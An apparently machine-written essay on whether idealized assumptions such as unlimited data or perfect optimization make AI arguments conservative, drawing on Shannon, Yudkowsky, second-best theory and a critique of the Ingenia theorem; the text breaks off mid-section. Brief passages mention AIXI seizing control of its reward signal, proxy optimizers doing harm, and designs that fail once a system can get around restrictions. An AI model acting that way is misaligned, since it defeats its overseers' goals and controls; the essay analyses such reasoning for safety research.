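# When idealized assumptions in AI arguments are not conservative

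## What an argument from ideal conditions claims

An argument from ideal conditions draws a conclusion about real systems from a case more favourable than any real one. In artificial intelligence (AI), that case is usually a learner with unlimited data, a computer of unlimited size or a perfect optimizer. The author shows that even this ideal system fails at some task, or that even this system is dangerous, and infers that the same is true of the systems people build. Sceptics who expect AI to stay limited rely on such arguments, and so do researchers who expect it to be dangerous. Some of these arguments are sound, but others have correct mathematics and still go wrong in the final inference from the ideal case to the real one.

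One example comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this can succeed when the person is not fully rational. They modelled the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner, which contains all of the person's skill and biases, turns those values into a policy, a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. The program is given information about the person's behaviour, but not the reward function or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assumed that this information includes the person's whole policy, without error, and that the program is also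 given the workings of the environment.

Even a program with perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour cannot recover their reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed policy. A woman who cycles to work every day may love cycling and plan well, hate cycling and always do what she likes least, or want nothing and cycle out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer cannot show which is right. Preferring the simplest account does not help either, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, because absurd accounts like the last two are among the simplest or close to it. They conclude that existing methods cannot settle on a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become". If perfect knowledge of behaviour is not enough, the incomplete records available to a real program will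 not be enough either.

A sceptical argument about AI has the same form. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. They argue that building a human-like AI is intractable even for this engineer, and they call the result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty in the real world. The engineer's data come from a data distribution, a rule that fixes how probable each possible example is. Each example here pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The engineer can draw as many examples from the distribution as they like but cannot see the rule itself.

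### Generous assumptions and conservative ones

Both are a fortiori arguments. They assume that a conclusion true in a harder or more generous case must also be true in the ordinary one. The author grants an unrealistic assumption, such as perfect data, to make the conclusion look stronger. Whether it really is stronger depends on whether the assumption is conservative, meaning that a conclusion true under it must also be true without it.

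Shannon (1950) used "conservative" in much this sense in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, where he argued that no machine could choose its moves by working through every continuation to the end of the game. He estimated about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and about forty moves a side, which gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon called the forty-move figure conservative because a typical game lasts about that long before someone resigns, whereas the machine would have to calculate on to checkmate. The true count is therefore higher, which strengthens his conclusion that the search is infeasible.

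An assumption is conservative only with respect to a particular conclusion. Assuming that games are short makes exhaustive search easier, so the assumption is safe in an argument that such a search takes too long but unsafe in an argument that it is feasible. Likewise, "unlimited computing power" is not conservative or unconservative in general, and much confusion comes from showing that it is conservative for one claim and then relying on it for another.

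The clearest cases use what mathematicians call a relaxation, which is a version of a problem with a constraint removed. Every solution to the original problem is still a solution to the relaxed one. Suppose a delivery firm must plan its vans' routes within a fuel limit. Without the limit, every plan that was acceptable before is still acceptable, and so are some new ones. If the fastest plan without the limit takes nine hours, no plan within the limit can take less.

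### Why the inference is sometimes valid

The reasoning about the vans is quite general, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let L be the set of methods available with limited resources, and U the set available with unlimited resources. Assume that

1. every method in L is also in U, and
2. the test of success is the same in both cases.

Suppose no method in U succeeds. If some method in L succeeded, it would belong to U by the first assumption and would succeed there by the second, which contradicts the supposition. So no method in L succeeds.

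Where success comes in degrees, the same reasoning gives a bound. If s(m) is the score of method m, the highest score in L cannot exceed the highest score in U:

max s(m) over L ≤ max s(m) over U.

If nothing scores above 60 percent with unlimited resources, nothing real does.

The first assumption usually holds because people can leave extra resources unused. For example, someone with an enormous computer can still run a small program on it. The second assumption holds when the author keeps the task the same in the ideal case.

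Armstrong and Mindermann's argument meets both conditions. A program with the whole policy can do anything that a program with a year of recordings can do, because it can generate recordings of the same kind for itself. Both programs also face the same test, which is to single out the person's true reward function. However, the conclusion applies only to methods in the set U, all of which work from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's values or ways of reasoning that no amount of observation could supply. Programs with such assumptions are outside U, so the theorem does not show that machines can never learn what people want.

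### Impossibility, prediction and guarantee

The proof covers conclusions that something is impossible because no available method succeeds. Authors also use ideal conditions to predict what an agent will do and to guarantee that a design will work, but the proof doesn't support either use.

Shannon proved that if chess players were allowed to pass instead of moving, White, who moves first, could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. No strategy for Black can therefore win against every possible defence, however large the computer running it, and this includes every strategy available to real players. But the theorem doesn't predict who will win when two club players try the game. It also doesn't guarantee White a draw in practice, because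 it shows that a drawing strategy exists without showing how to find it.

**Prediction.** The trouble with predictions is easiest to see in a case with three actions. An optimizer often works with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers really want, such as a learned reward score. Suppose the values are these:

| Action | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
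| C | 100 | −50 |

A searcher who can find only A and B picks B, which scores higher on the proxy, and obtains a true value of 2. A perfect searcher finds all three options, picks C and obtains −50. A perfect optimizer of this proxy therefore does great harm, but it doesn't follow that a weaker optimizer does harm, and in this example the weaker one does none. Even a careful proof of the claim about the perfect optimizer would not establish the claim about the weaker one.

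This does not contradict the subset proof. The perfect searcher has every option the limited searcher has, including action B, and its best proxy score is higher, 100 against 2. But a prediction concerns the option an agent picks, and the best option in a larger set may be absent from the smaller one. The prediction does carry over if the perfect searcher's unique choice is among the options the limited searcher can find and the limited searcher reliably takes the best of those, because the two then make the same choice. Anyone who relies on this has to show that both conditions hold in the particular case.

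The same gap appears when theorists study optimal policies. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward, which is the average reward over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The definition ignores how hard the policy is to find, and a bounded agent, one with limited computation, memory and time, may never find it. Shannon joked that two chess players of unlimited intellect would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw. This describes perfect play correctly but is useless for predicting a chess tournament.

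Edgar Allan Poe made this mistake in an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued that a human being must be hiding inside, partly because the Turk sometimes lost. According to Shannon, Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally, and concluded that a real machine would never lose. Shannon called this a clear non sequitur. The Turk did have a chess master inside, however. Finding a flaw in an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false.

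A designer who offers a guarantee shows that a system would behave well if it were ideal and expects the real system to do the same. This inference is invalid. Every solution of the real problem also solves the relaxed problem, but the converse need not hold. For example, the fastest route without a fuel limit may leave the van out of fuel before it arrives. Similarly, if we swap the true values in the table so that B is worth −50 and C is worth 50, the perfect searcher does well, but the searcher who can find only A and B does harm.

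*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) introduced the term "robustness to scaling down" for AI designs that don't depend on the system being powerful enough. One design that lacks this robustness is a system that predicts what humans would think of its plans and carries out only those they would approve. With perfect predictions, it does nothing that the predicted humans would reject. With weaker predictions, it makes mistakes, which may multiply as the system stacks one predicted human on another, and it can end up pursuing what amounts to a random goal. Garrabrant doubted that any design could keep working at low ability and asked instead that it fail gracefully.

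He also described the opposite fault, a design that works only while the system is too weak to find a way around its restrictions. In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi summarized the two faults by asking whether the design breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works only there. A design that does not break in the limit may still work only there. The second question seems easier to neglect. In *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post published by the AI safety company Conjecture, the author admits to having only recently seen the value of such robustness, though the danger of scaling up had always looked obvious.

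### Why alignment theorists reason from unlimited resources

Despite these limits, one school of alignment research begins by assuming computers that could never exist. Its members mostly do so for another purpose, to find out what they do not yet understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the essay that colleagues treat as the standard reference. He calls the method unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave, or how one would write it, with more computing power than the physical world could supply.

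Yudkowsky's central example is Shannon's chess paper. The exhaustive search that Shannon dismissed as impractical would play perfectly. It lists every move and every reply to the end of each game, then works backwards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost. Every game must end because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Poe also argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows by necessity from the last and no chess move does. Yudkowsky admires the sophistication of this argument but observes that it is entirely wrong. A machine does not need each move to follow from the last if it can search through all of them. Someone in Poe's position lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves, so even an arbitrarily large computer would not have helped him.

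Yudkowsky's principle is that anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. The subset proof applies here too, with the methods people know in place of the methods that exist. Anyone who knew a practical method would also know one for the unlimited machine, because the practical method would run on it. The principle is sound, but its conclusions can become outdated as people discover new methods. In 1836 nobody knew how to solve chess with unlimited computing power, but by 1950 people did.

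Knowing how to solve a problem in principle can leave most of the work undone, as Yudkowsky himself stresses. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. After describing the perfect method, Shannon had also given a practical one, which looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position by counting pieces and other advantages. Even so, he estimated that a program looking three moves ahead for each side would have to score about a billion positions, which would take over sixteen minutes a move if it scored a million a second. Programmers needed further ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

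Chess may also make the method look better than it is, because practical chess programs kept the general shape of the ideal search. The method works less well for sorting. A computer with unlimited time could sort a list by trying every possible order until it found the right one. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and no useful sorting program works anything like that.

The institute used this principle to choose what to study. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2015), proposed looking for problems that researchers couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. In 2015 nobody knew what program to run on it. An exhaustive search can find models of the world that predict the machine's sensor readings,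 but the models are opaque, and the method provides no way to identify the carbon atoms in them so that the program can count diamonds. Soares contrasted this with answering questions about pictures or conversations, which researchers already knew how to do by brute force, given a tamper-proof box to score the answers. They lacked only a practical method. Practical systems for both pictures and conversations have since come from training large neural networks rather than from trimming down the brute-force search. This bears out his claim that ordinary research would solve such problems, but it gives less reason to treat the ideal solution as a guide to the practical one.

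John Wentworth drew a similar method from the planning of ordinary projects. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles does not need to plan around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car has to think much harder about where to charge. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) argues that computing power and data are growing so fast that alignment researchers should plan as if both were plentiful. With enough of both, researchers basically know how to get the best possible predictions from a given dataset, for instance by approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and favours the short ones. Researchers should therefore assume they can make such predictions and ask what problems remain, since those are likely to be the hard part.

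A commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that some failures appear only in the limit and not in existing programs, and that such a failure might be a quirk of the particular ideal algorithm. Wentworth conceded that his post had said too little about this. He replied that removing the limits on data and computation relaxes the problem, and a relaxed problem can never be harder than the original. Researchers are allowed to use Solomonoff induction but don't have to, so if they can avoid a failure by not using it, the problem was easy. Only a failure that no known method avoids, even with unlimited resources, is a good candidate for a hard problem. The reply is correct, and it narrows the method considerably, because showing that one ideal agent misbehaves does not by itself identify a hard problem.

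Soares had met a related objection five years earlier. Jacob Cannell suggested that vast computing power might make a problem harder, because a program with that much power would try to extrapolate the world far into a future of exploding complexity. Soares answered, correctly as a matter of logic, that one could always leave the extra power unused. Kaj Sotala then raised a version of the objection that is harder to dismiss. He wrote that extra computing power might not make the problem literally harder, but assuming it could lead researchers to search in the wrong places. He suspected that the diamond puzzle was an example. A mind with unlimited computation can describe everything in terms of its lowest-level physics, and then it has to work out where the diamonds are in that description. A limited mind keeps several models at different levels of detail and switches between them as its goals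 require, so the puzzle takes a different form for it. The subset proof doesn't address Sotala's objection, because it concerns which problems have solutions, and he was talking about how people find them.

Yudkowsky had other reasons for using the method besides clearing up confusion. An exact specification lets people argue about its consequences. When critics pointed out that AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computation, would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. He also thought that more capable agents might resemble the ideal more closely, as modern chess programs look from outside as if they simply play good moves. This prediction needs its own evidence. Finally, he thought the AI programs of the day were too simple to show the behaviour in question, but this reason has weakened as the programs have improved.

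Yudkowsky acknowledged several pitfalls. Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed. A theorist can also simplify away the thing that was confusing. His example is the question of how an agent could trust a successor that it designs. Letting the agent simulate the successor exactly makes the question trivial, but only because the agent is then larger than its successor, and the point was to understand agents that build something at least as capable as themselves. Or the theorist may put the difficulty into a residual term, a symbol for "all the other effects" that nobody knows how to calculate. Yudkowsky warned that a paper being too easy to write is a sign of either of these last two mistakes.

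Yudkowsky also distinguished unlimited computing power from other simplifications that often accompany it. In many idealized models, the agent knows its environment perfectly, the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, and a barrier between the agent and everything else lets through only sensations and commands. Extra computing power removes none of an agent's options, but the barrier does, because an agent behind it cannot damage or rewrite its own machinery, as a real one might. A model with such a barrier therefore violates the first assumption of the subset proof, and even a conclusion of impossibility may not carry over to real agents.

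## How to check whether a granted assumption is conservative

Readers can easily overlook a barrier between an agent and the world when the same assumption also grants the agent a lot of computing power. Five checks help to find such restrictions and mismatches. They work best in this order, because careful reading is usually enough for the early ones, while the later ones may need calculation or evidence.

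1. Does the grant only add options, or does it force the system to use them?
2. Is it still the same problem?
3. Who else receives the grant?
4. Does the result hold at levels real systems can reach, or only in the limit?
5. If the author makes several grants, do they combine safely?

An argument that fails a check has a gap, though other evidence may fill it.

### Does the grant only add options?

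One sign that a granted assumption is not conservative is that the conclusion depends on the ideal system using everything it has. For comparison, a cook who may use any amount of salt can make every dish that a cook with one spoonful can make, but a cook who must use a kilogram can't.

This check was the central issue in Maxwell and Wentworth's exchange about relaxed problems. One failure Maxwell had in mind was the "malign universal prior", a suspected way for outside agents to manipulate Solomonoff induction. Wentworth replied with a useful rule of thumb: if a relaxed problem ever looks harder than the original, someone has made a mistake. Often the mistake is treating something the relaxed problem allows as something it requires.

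Wentworth's own post makes this mistake easy. It recommends asking what would go wrong if the parts of an AI that model the world ran an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Because that question specifies the method, the answer may list only that method's faults.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, defended the assumption of unlimited computing power on different grounds. He thought its main use was to show which parts of a problem people can solve without solving the rest. He also expected most good finite algorithms to approach some tidy behaviour in the limit, so an infinite algorithm would be a sensible place to start looking for a finite one. Brute-force search, for instance, is simpler than backpropagation, which works out how to adjust the connections in a neural network. Hobson's defence is about how to find ideas, so it can hold even where the a fortiori inference fails. But his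 expectation about finite algorithms is sometimes wrong, as it is for sorting.

"Perfect optimization" is more likely to fail this check than "unlimited computing power". An agent with unlimited computing power can examine every action and still choose a modest one, but a perfect optimizer must, by definition, choose whatever scores highest. In the earlier example with three actions, the requirement to maximize the proxy forces a perfect optimizer to take C and do great harm, while another system with the same resources could examine all three actions and choose B.

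### Is it still the same problem?

The subset proof assumes that the test of success stays the same. A reader can check this by comparing the tasks in the ideal case with the real tasks, then comparing the standards of success, and then seeing whether the result concerns every case or one particular case.

Consider a lock with a four-digit code that allows ten attempts. There are 10,000 possible codes, so no list of ten guesses opens every such lock, even if the thief has unlimited computing power. A worst-case result like this one shows that no method works on every case in a class, but leaves open how any particular case fares. If the owner of one lock has left it on 0000, a thief may open it on the first attempt. It would be a mistake to infer from the result that this lock is safe, because the result only rules out a method that opens every lock. The assumption of unlimited computing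 power is harmless here and doesn't cause that mistake.

The order of words like "every" and "some" matters too. Each lock has a guess that opens it immediately, even though no single guess does this for every lock. An author can prove that no single method handles all cases and then write as though some case defeats all methods.

Loosening the standard of success keeps an impossibility argument conservative, but tightening it does not. If no forecaster, even with perfect instruments, can predict next month's temperature to within ten degrees, then none can predict it to within one degree, because any forecast that met the stricter standard would also meet the looser one. But a proof that nobody can predict the temperature exactly is no evidence that nobody can predict it to within one degree. The same applies to the range of tasks. If the ideal system has to handle situations that a real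 one would never meet, its task is harder in that respect, so giving it better abilities than a real system no longer guarantees that the assumptions as a whole are conservative.

### Who else receives the grant?

A granted assumption can also help an opponent. Suppose a sender encrypts a message with a 128-bit key. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so an eavesdropper who tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If only the sender gets an unlimited computer, the message is at least as safe as before, but if the eavesdropper gets one too, she can try every key and read the message. The sender is then worse off despite having more options. No short key can protect a long message against an eavesdropper with unlimited computation, but this is no reason to distrust short keys in the real world.

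A little notation shows how this fits with the subset proof. Let s(m, e) be the sender's score when the sender uses method m and the opponent responds with e. The best score the sender can guarantee is

max over m of ( min over e of s(m, e) ).

Adding methods for the sender can't lower this number, and adding responses for the opponent can't raise it. A granted assumption that adds both can move the number either way, so the author has to work out which effect is larger.

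The other party may be the thing that the ideal system is studying, even if it isn't hostile. For example, a monitor with unlimited computing power could predict what any program people run today will do by running a complete copy of it first. This doesn't assure us that a monitor could do the same for a program more powerful than itself, because it could not finish running the copy in time. Yudkowsky's example of an agent that trusts its successor after simulating it exactly has the same flaw, because it grants extra computing power to the agent but not to the successor.

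The sign that a granted assumption is not conservative is that it increases a second party's powers when they would not grow in reality, or leaves them fixed when they would. That party could be an attacker, a competitor, a user or another AI system.

### Does the result hold below the limit?

Consider a program that stores every training example in a table. It gives the stored answer for any situation in the table and guesses otherwise. Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts describe each situation, and the correct answer is also yes or no. There are 2^300 possible situations, or about 2 × 10^90. With unlimited data, the table eventually contains all of them, and the program is always right. With 10^15 examples, the table covers at most about 5 in every 10^76 situations. If all situations are equally likely, the program will guess almost every time.

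By comparison, another program assumes the answer depends on just one of the 300 facts and picks the fact that best fits its examples. If the assumption is true, twenty random examples are nearly always enough to find the right rule. There are 600 possible rules, since each fact could indicate either yes or no. A typical wrong rule has about one chance in a million of fitting all twenty examples, so the chance that any wrong rule fits them all is less than one in a thousand.

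The only important difference between the two programs is their inductive bias, the built-in preferences that lead a learner to one generalization over others that fit the same data. Unlimited data makes this difference irrelevant because it removes the need to generalize. The two programs are therefore equally good with unlimited data, but which one people use may still matter when data is limited.

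Assuming unlimited data can even rank the programs in the wrong order. Suppose the correct answer is whatever the majority of three particular facts indicate. The one-fact program can then be right at most three-quarters of the time, however much data it has, so the table is more accurate with unlimited data. But with 10^15 examples, the table is right about half the time and the one-fact program about three-quarters of the time.

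If the ideal system succeeds by going through every case, that is a sign that the granted assumption is not conservative. A simple remedy is to redo the calculation with a number someone could actually reach. Arguments like Armstrong and Mindermann's do not have this problem because the program fails even with unlimited data, and less data would not help.

Which quantity goes to infinity also matters. With n examples and d yes-or-no facts, the table covers at most a fraction n/2^d of the situations. Coverage can rise to 100 percent if n grows while d stays fixed, but it falls to zero if d grows while n stays fixed. An author who writes "in the limit" therefore has to say what grows, and how fast it grows compared with everything else.

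#### Limits of properties and properties of limits

Physicists often treat a very large number of atoms as infinite, which raises a subtler version of this problem. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of using infinity. One is to calculate a property for larger and larger finite systems and find the value it approaches, called the limit property. The other is to imagine a single infinite system, called the limit system, and work out its properties. People tend to assume both methods give the same result.

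Norton tests this assumption by comparing the surface area of simple shapes with their volume. He starts with a sphere of radius 1 and enlarges it by inserting a longer and longer cylinder between its two halves to make a capsule, by expanding it equally in all directions, or by stretching it along one axis into an ellipsoid.

| How the sphere grows | Ratio of area to volume approaches | Limit system | Ratio for the limit system |
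|---|---|---|---|
| Into a longer capsule | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Equally in all directions | 0 | None | None |
| Into a longer ellipsoid | 3π/4, about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good guide to a capsule whose cylindrical part is 100 units long, which has a ratio of about 2.01. The expanding sphere has no limit system, because every point on an infinite sphere would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and there are no such points. The ellipsoid does have a limit system, the infinite cylinder, but it gives the wrong ratio for every long ellipsoid. However long an ellipsoid gets, it still tapers and fills only two-thirds of the cylinder that would just enclose it, so stretching it further does not remove the error.

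The same can happen with physical laws. Norton describes a row of equal masses joined by springs. A finite row, however long, conserves energy, and if it is at rest, it stays at rest. If the row is infinite, the equations of motion also allow it to start moving by itself, with no cause, so energy need not be conserved. Each mass moves because its neighbour further along the row pushes or pulls it, and that neighbour moves because of the next one. This can't happen in a finite row, because the last mass has no further neighbour to move it.

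Norton concludes that when finite and infinite systems differ, the finite ones take priority. Physicists already follow this rule when they add conditions to an infinite model to rule out behaviour that no finite system shows. The rule is sensible for AI too. An agent with infinite memory, or a learner that has already seen everything, is a limit system. If such an agent behaves strangely, the next step is to check whether agents with more and more memory come to behave that way too.

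Even a correct limit property can mislead if systems approach it unevenly. Norton uses the function (x/L)^(2n), which is smooth for every finite n. With L = 1, as n grows, the value goes to 0 for every x between 0 and 1, stays at 1 when x is exactly 1, and grows without bound when x is larger. The limit therefore has a jump at x = 1 that no finite case has, and mathematicians call such a limit singular. When n is 1,000, the value at x = 0.99 is about 0.000000002, so the limit of 0 is an excellent approximation, but at x = 0.9999 the value is still 0.82. No single n is large enough for every x below 1, because the n required grows as x gets closer to 1.

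### Do several grants combine safely?

Many arguments idealize several things at once, and others idealize only one. Both can go wrong when the idealized features interact. Suppose a baker uses a program that always forecasts twenty more loaves than the shop will sell. The baker has learned this and always bakes twenty fewer than the forecast.

| | Baker subtracts twenty | Baker follows the forecast |
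|---|---|---|
| Forecast is twenty too high | Right number of loaves | Twenty too many |
| Forecast is perfect | Twenty too few | Right number of loaves |

Suppose a shop's forecast is twenty loaves too high, but its baker habitually makes twenty fewer than forecast, so the shop bakes exactly the right number. An author who assumes a perfect forecast but keeps the baker's habit will find that the shop runs twenty loaves short. This doesn't show that the real shop, with its worse forecast, does even worse. An author who instead assumes that the baker follows the real forecast will find that the shop wastes twenty loaves. If both assumptions are granted, the shop again bakes the right number.

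#### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about such interactions, the theory of the second best. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) traces it to a conversation between them at the London School of Economics about problems, such as customs unions, where the ideal policy was out of reach. In these problems, applying the ideal policy's rules piecemeal didn't produce the best available policy. Lancaster illustrated this with an economy of three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But since the first monopoly charges more than that, the government should generally let the regulated one do so too.

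Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem states that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others, even where that is still possible. The proof starts with quantities x₁, …, xₙ, a goal F to maximize and a constraint G = 0 that limits how much of everything is available. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

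Fᵢ is the rate at which F rises as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ is the rate at which xᵢ uses up what the constraint allows. The left side is the amount of xₙ worth giving up for a little more xᵢ, and the right side is the amount one has to give up. Lipsey and Lancaster then make one of these equations fail by requiring F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1, and solve the problem again. In the new solution, each of the other equations has an extra factor that in general is not 1.

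*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) gives an example with fruit. Someone's welfare from a apples, b bananas and c cherries is ab + bc + ca, and the constraint is a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1. The best choice is about 0.577 of an apple and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. One of the two conditions for this optimum amounts to having equal quantities of bananas and cherries. Suppose some restriction forces the other condition to be off by a factor of two. Equal quantities are still possible, and the best welfare they allow is about 1.097. But 0.328 of an apple, 0.626 of a banana and 0.946 of a cherry give 1.108. Meeting the condition that can still be met therefore makes the person worse off, though here only by about 1 percent, and the theorem doesn't imply that the loss is large.

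Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about economics, but their proof concerns optimization in general. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that it may apply wherever people combine several criteria into one score and cannot improve on one without giving up some of another. Possible applications he suggests include choosing between scientific theories and improving the performance of algorithms. His own example is a society whose value is the product of its freedom, equality and security. Its two conditions for the ideal balance are the same equation rearranged, since both require freedom to equal twice the square of equality times security. Breaking one therefore breaks the other, so the example can't show that it is unwise to meet a condition that one could still meet. Daoust's example can show this, and Wiens's general point doesn't depend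 on his own example.

#### What the theorem leaves open

Wiens points out that not every shortfall from an ideal triggers the theorem, which people often take to mean that approaching an ideal is pointless unless one can reach it. In his model, a restriction triggers it by preventing the ideal balance between two quantities. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the result depends on the quantities not being separable. If each quantity contributes to the total independently of the others, and more of each is always better, then getting as close as possible to the ideal is still a sensible policy.

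Checking whether granted assumptions are conservative means finding out whether the idealized features interact. Daoust lists three signs of interaction. Some things work only together, like a car and petrol. Some replace each other, like two cars when a person needs only one. Others are good separately but bad in combination, like driving and drinking alcohol. If an author's granted assumptions show any of these patterns, their separate effects are a poor guide to their joint effect.

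In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) later summarized the theory of second best as showing that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context. The same is true of information. *The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that more knowledge does not necessarily lead to better decisions, even if acquiring and processing it costs nothing. In the baker's shop, for example, a perfect forecast makes things worse until the baker drops the old habit.

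Claims of impossibility are easier to protect, provided the author makes all the grants at the same time. When the grants meet the two conditions of the subset proof, if no method can do a task with both unlimited data and unlimited computing power, none can do it with only one of them or neither. The reverse doesn't follow. A car without petrol won't get anyone to work, and neither will petrol without a car, but the two together can. Similarly, separate proofs that unlimited data is not enough and that unlimited computing power is not enough don't settle whether both together would be.

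### When idealization is harmless

Philosophers who know these dangers well still see good uses for idealization. *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2023) discusses its uses in political philosophy. Sometimes the ideal is part of the question, as when someone asks what a perfectly just society would be like. Sometimes leaving out details helps people reach an answer faster. An ideal may also help explain facts about the imperfect world, such as why one unjust state is preferable to another.

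McPherson and Plunkett also describe three ways idealization can fail. The ideal may be irrelevant, just as someone comparing the heights of two mountains doesn't need to know the height of the tallest mountain in the world. Conclusions about the ideal may not carry over. For example, a speed limit that would be best if everyone obeyed the traffic laws could be disastrous with real drivers. And an idealization may remove the features that made the problem pressing. McPherson and Plunkett therefore recommend discussing particular idealizations instead of arguing about "ideal theory" as a whole, which is good advice for arguments about AI as well.

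In physics, the strongest case for infinite models comes from phase transitions, such as the melting of ice. In the standard mathematics, a perfectly sharp transition can occur only in a system with infinitely many particles, and some physicists and philosophers have concluded that the infinite model is indispensable. Yet ice melts in a glass of water, which has finitely many particles. According to Norton, the change in the glass is so rapid that nobody can tell it from a perfectly sharp one. It resembles (x/L)^(2n) when n is around 10^23, where the limit is an extremely good approximation almost everywhere. On his view, the trend in large finite systems explains the transition, and nobody needs to suppose that an infinite system exists. The physicist Michael Fisher noted that experiments on small samples show a rounded transition instead of a sharp one, as one would expect if Norton is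 right.

The mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford gave another defence. He regarded infinite systems as approximations to large finite ones, and valued them because they remove inessential complications at the boundaries. But it is hard to know which complications are inessential. In the row of masses and springs, for example, the boundary stops the row from moving by itself.

*Unlocking Limits* offers a way to use such models without taking them literally. It argues that a model needs a "key", a rule for turning features of the model into claims about the real system. In a limit model, the features are limits of the real system's features, so the key must specify how the two are related. A reader can check an argument about unlimited data in the same way, by looking for an account of how the result changes as the amount of data falls to a realistic level.

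Norton's example of a falling object shows what a satisfactory account looks like. Without air resistance, an object dropped from rest has a speed of gt after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a weak resistance of strength k, its speed is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)). When kt is small, the simple formula is too high by a fraction of about kt/2. If k is 0.1 per second, the error is about 0.5 percent after a tenth of a second, so ignoring the air is harmless. After ten seconds, the simple formula is 58 percent too high. The error keeps growing because the real object approaches a maximum speed while the imaginary one keeps accelerating.

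## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned even with unlimited data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with perfect data, Dr. Ingenia, and call their result the Ingenia theorem. Their argument is a good test of these checks because it fails even though every advantage they list for the engineer is conservative. As a statement about learning in general, the theorem follows from a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. But it doesn't support their conclusion, which is about learning human behaviour in particular.

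### What the engineer receives

Ingenia has unbiased samples, error-free data, a free choice of method and a low standard to meet. The method needs only a small chance of success, and the AI has to match human behaviour only slightly more often than chance would. Computationalism, the view that human thought is a form of computation, also implies that some algorithm meets this standard, because whatever algorithm produces people's behaviour would meet it.

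Real engineers are worse off than Ingenia because they train on text scraped from the internet, often without its context, and rarely know who wrote it or in what situation. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's, which they prove to be intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will fail rigorous tests. The Dutch magazine Computable reported more bluntly that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning.

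All five advantages pass the first check because none of them removes an option. The problem is an extra requirement placed on Ingenia that is not on the list.

### The problem in full

The formal version of the problem is called AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a human might show in situation s.

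Given a whole number K and a way of drawing pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the draw of examples,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score from guessing. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, it is 20 percent. The terms δ(n) and ε(n) can be any "non-negligible" functions, meaning that for some fixed power d they stay above 1/n^d once n is large enough. For example, 1/n² is non-negligible, but 1/2^n is not. K is the memory available to store the program.

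A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. When n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that the finished AI can run in polynomial time, so any intractability comes from finding the program, not from running it.

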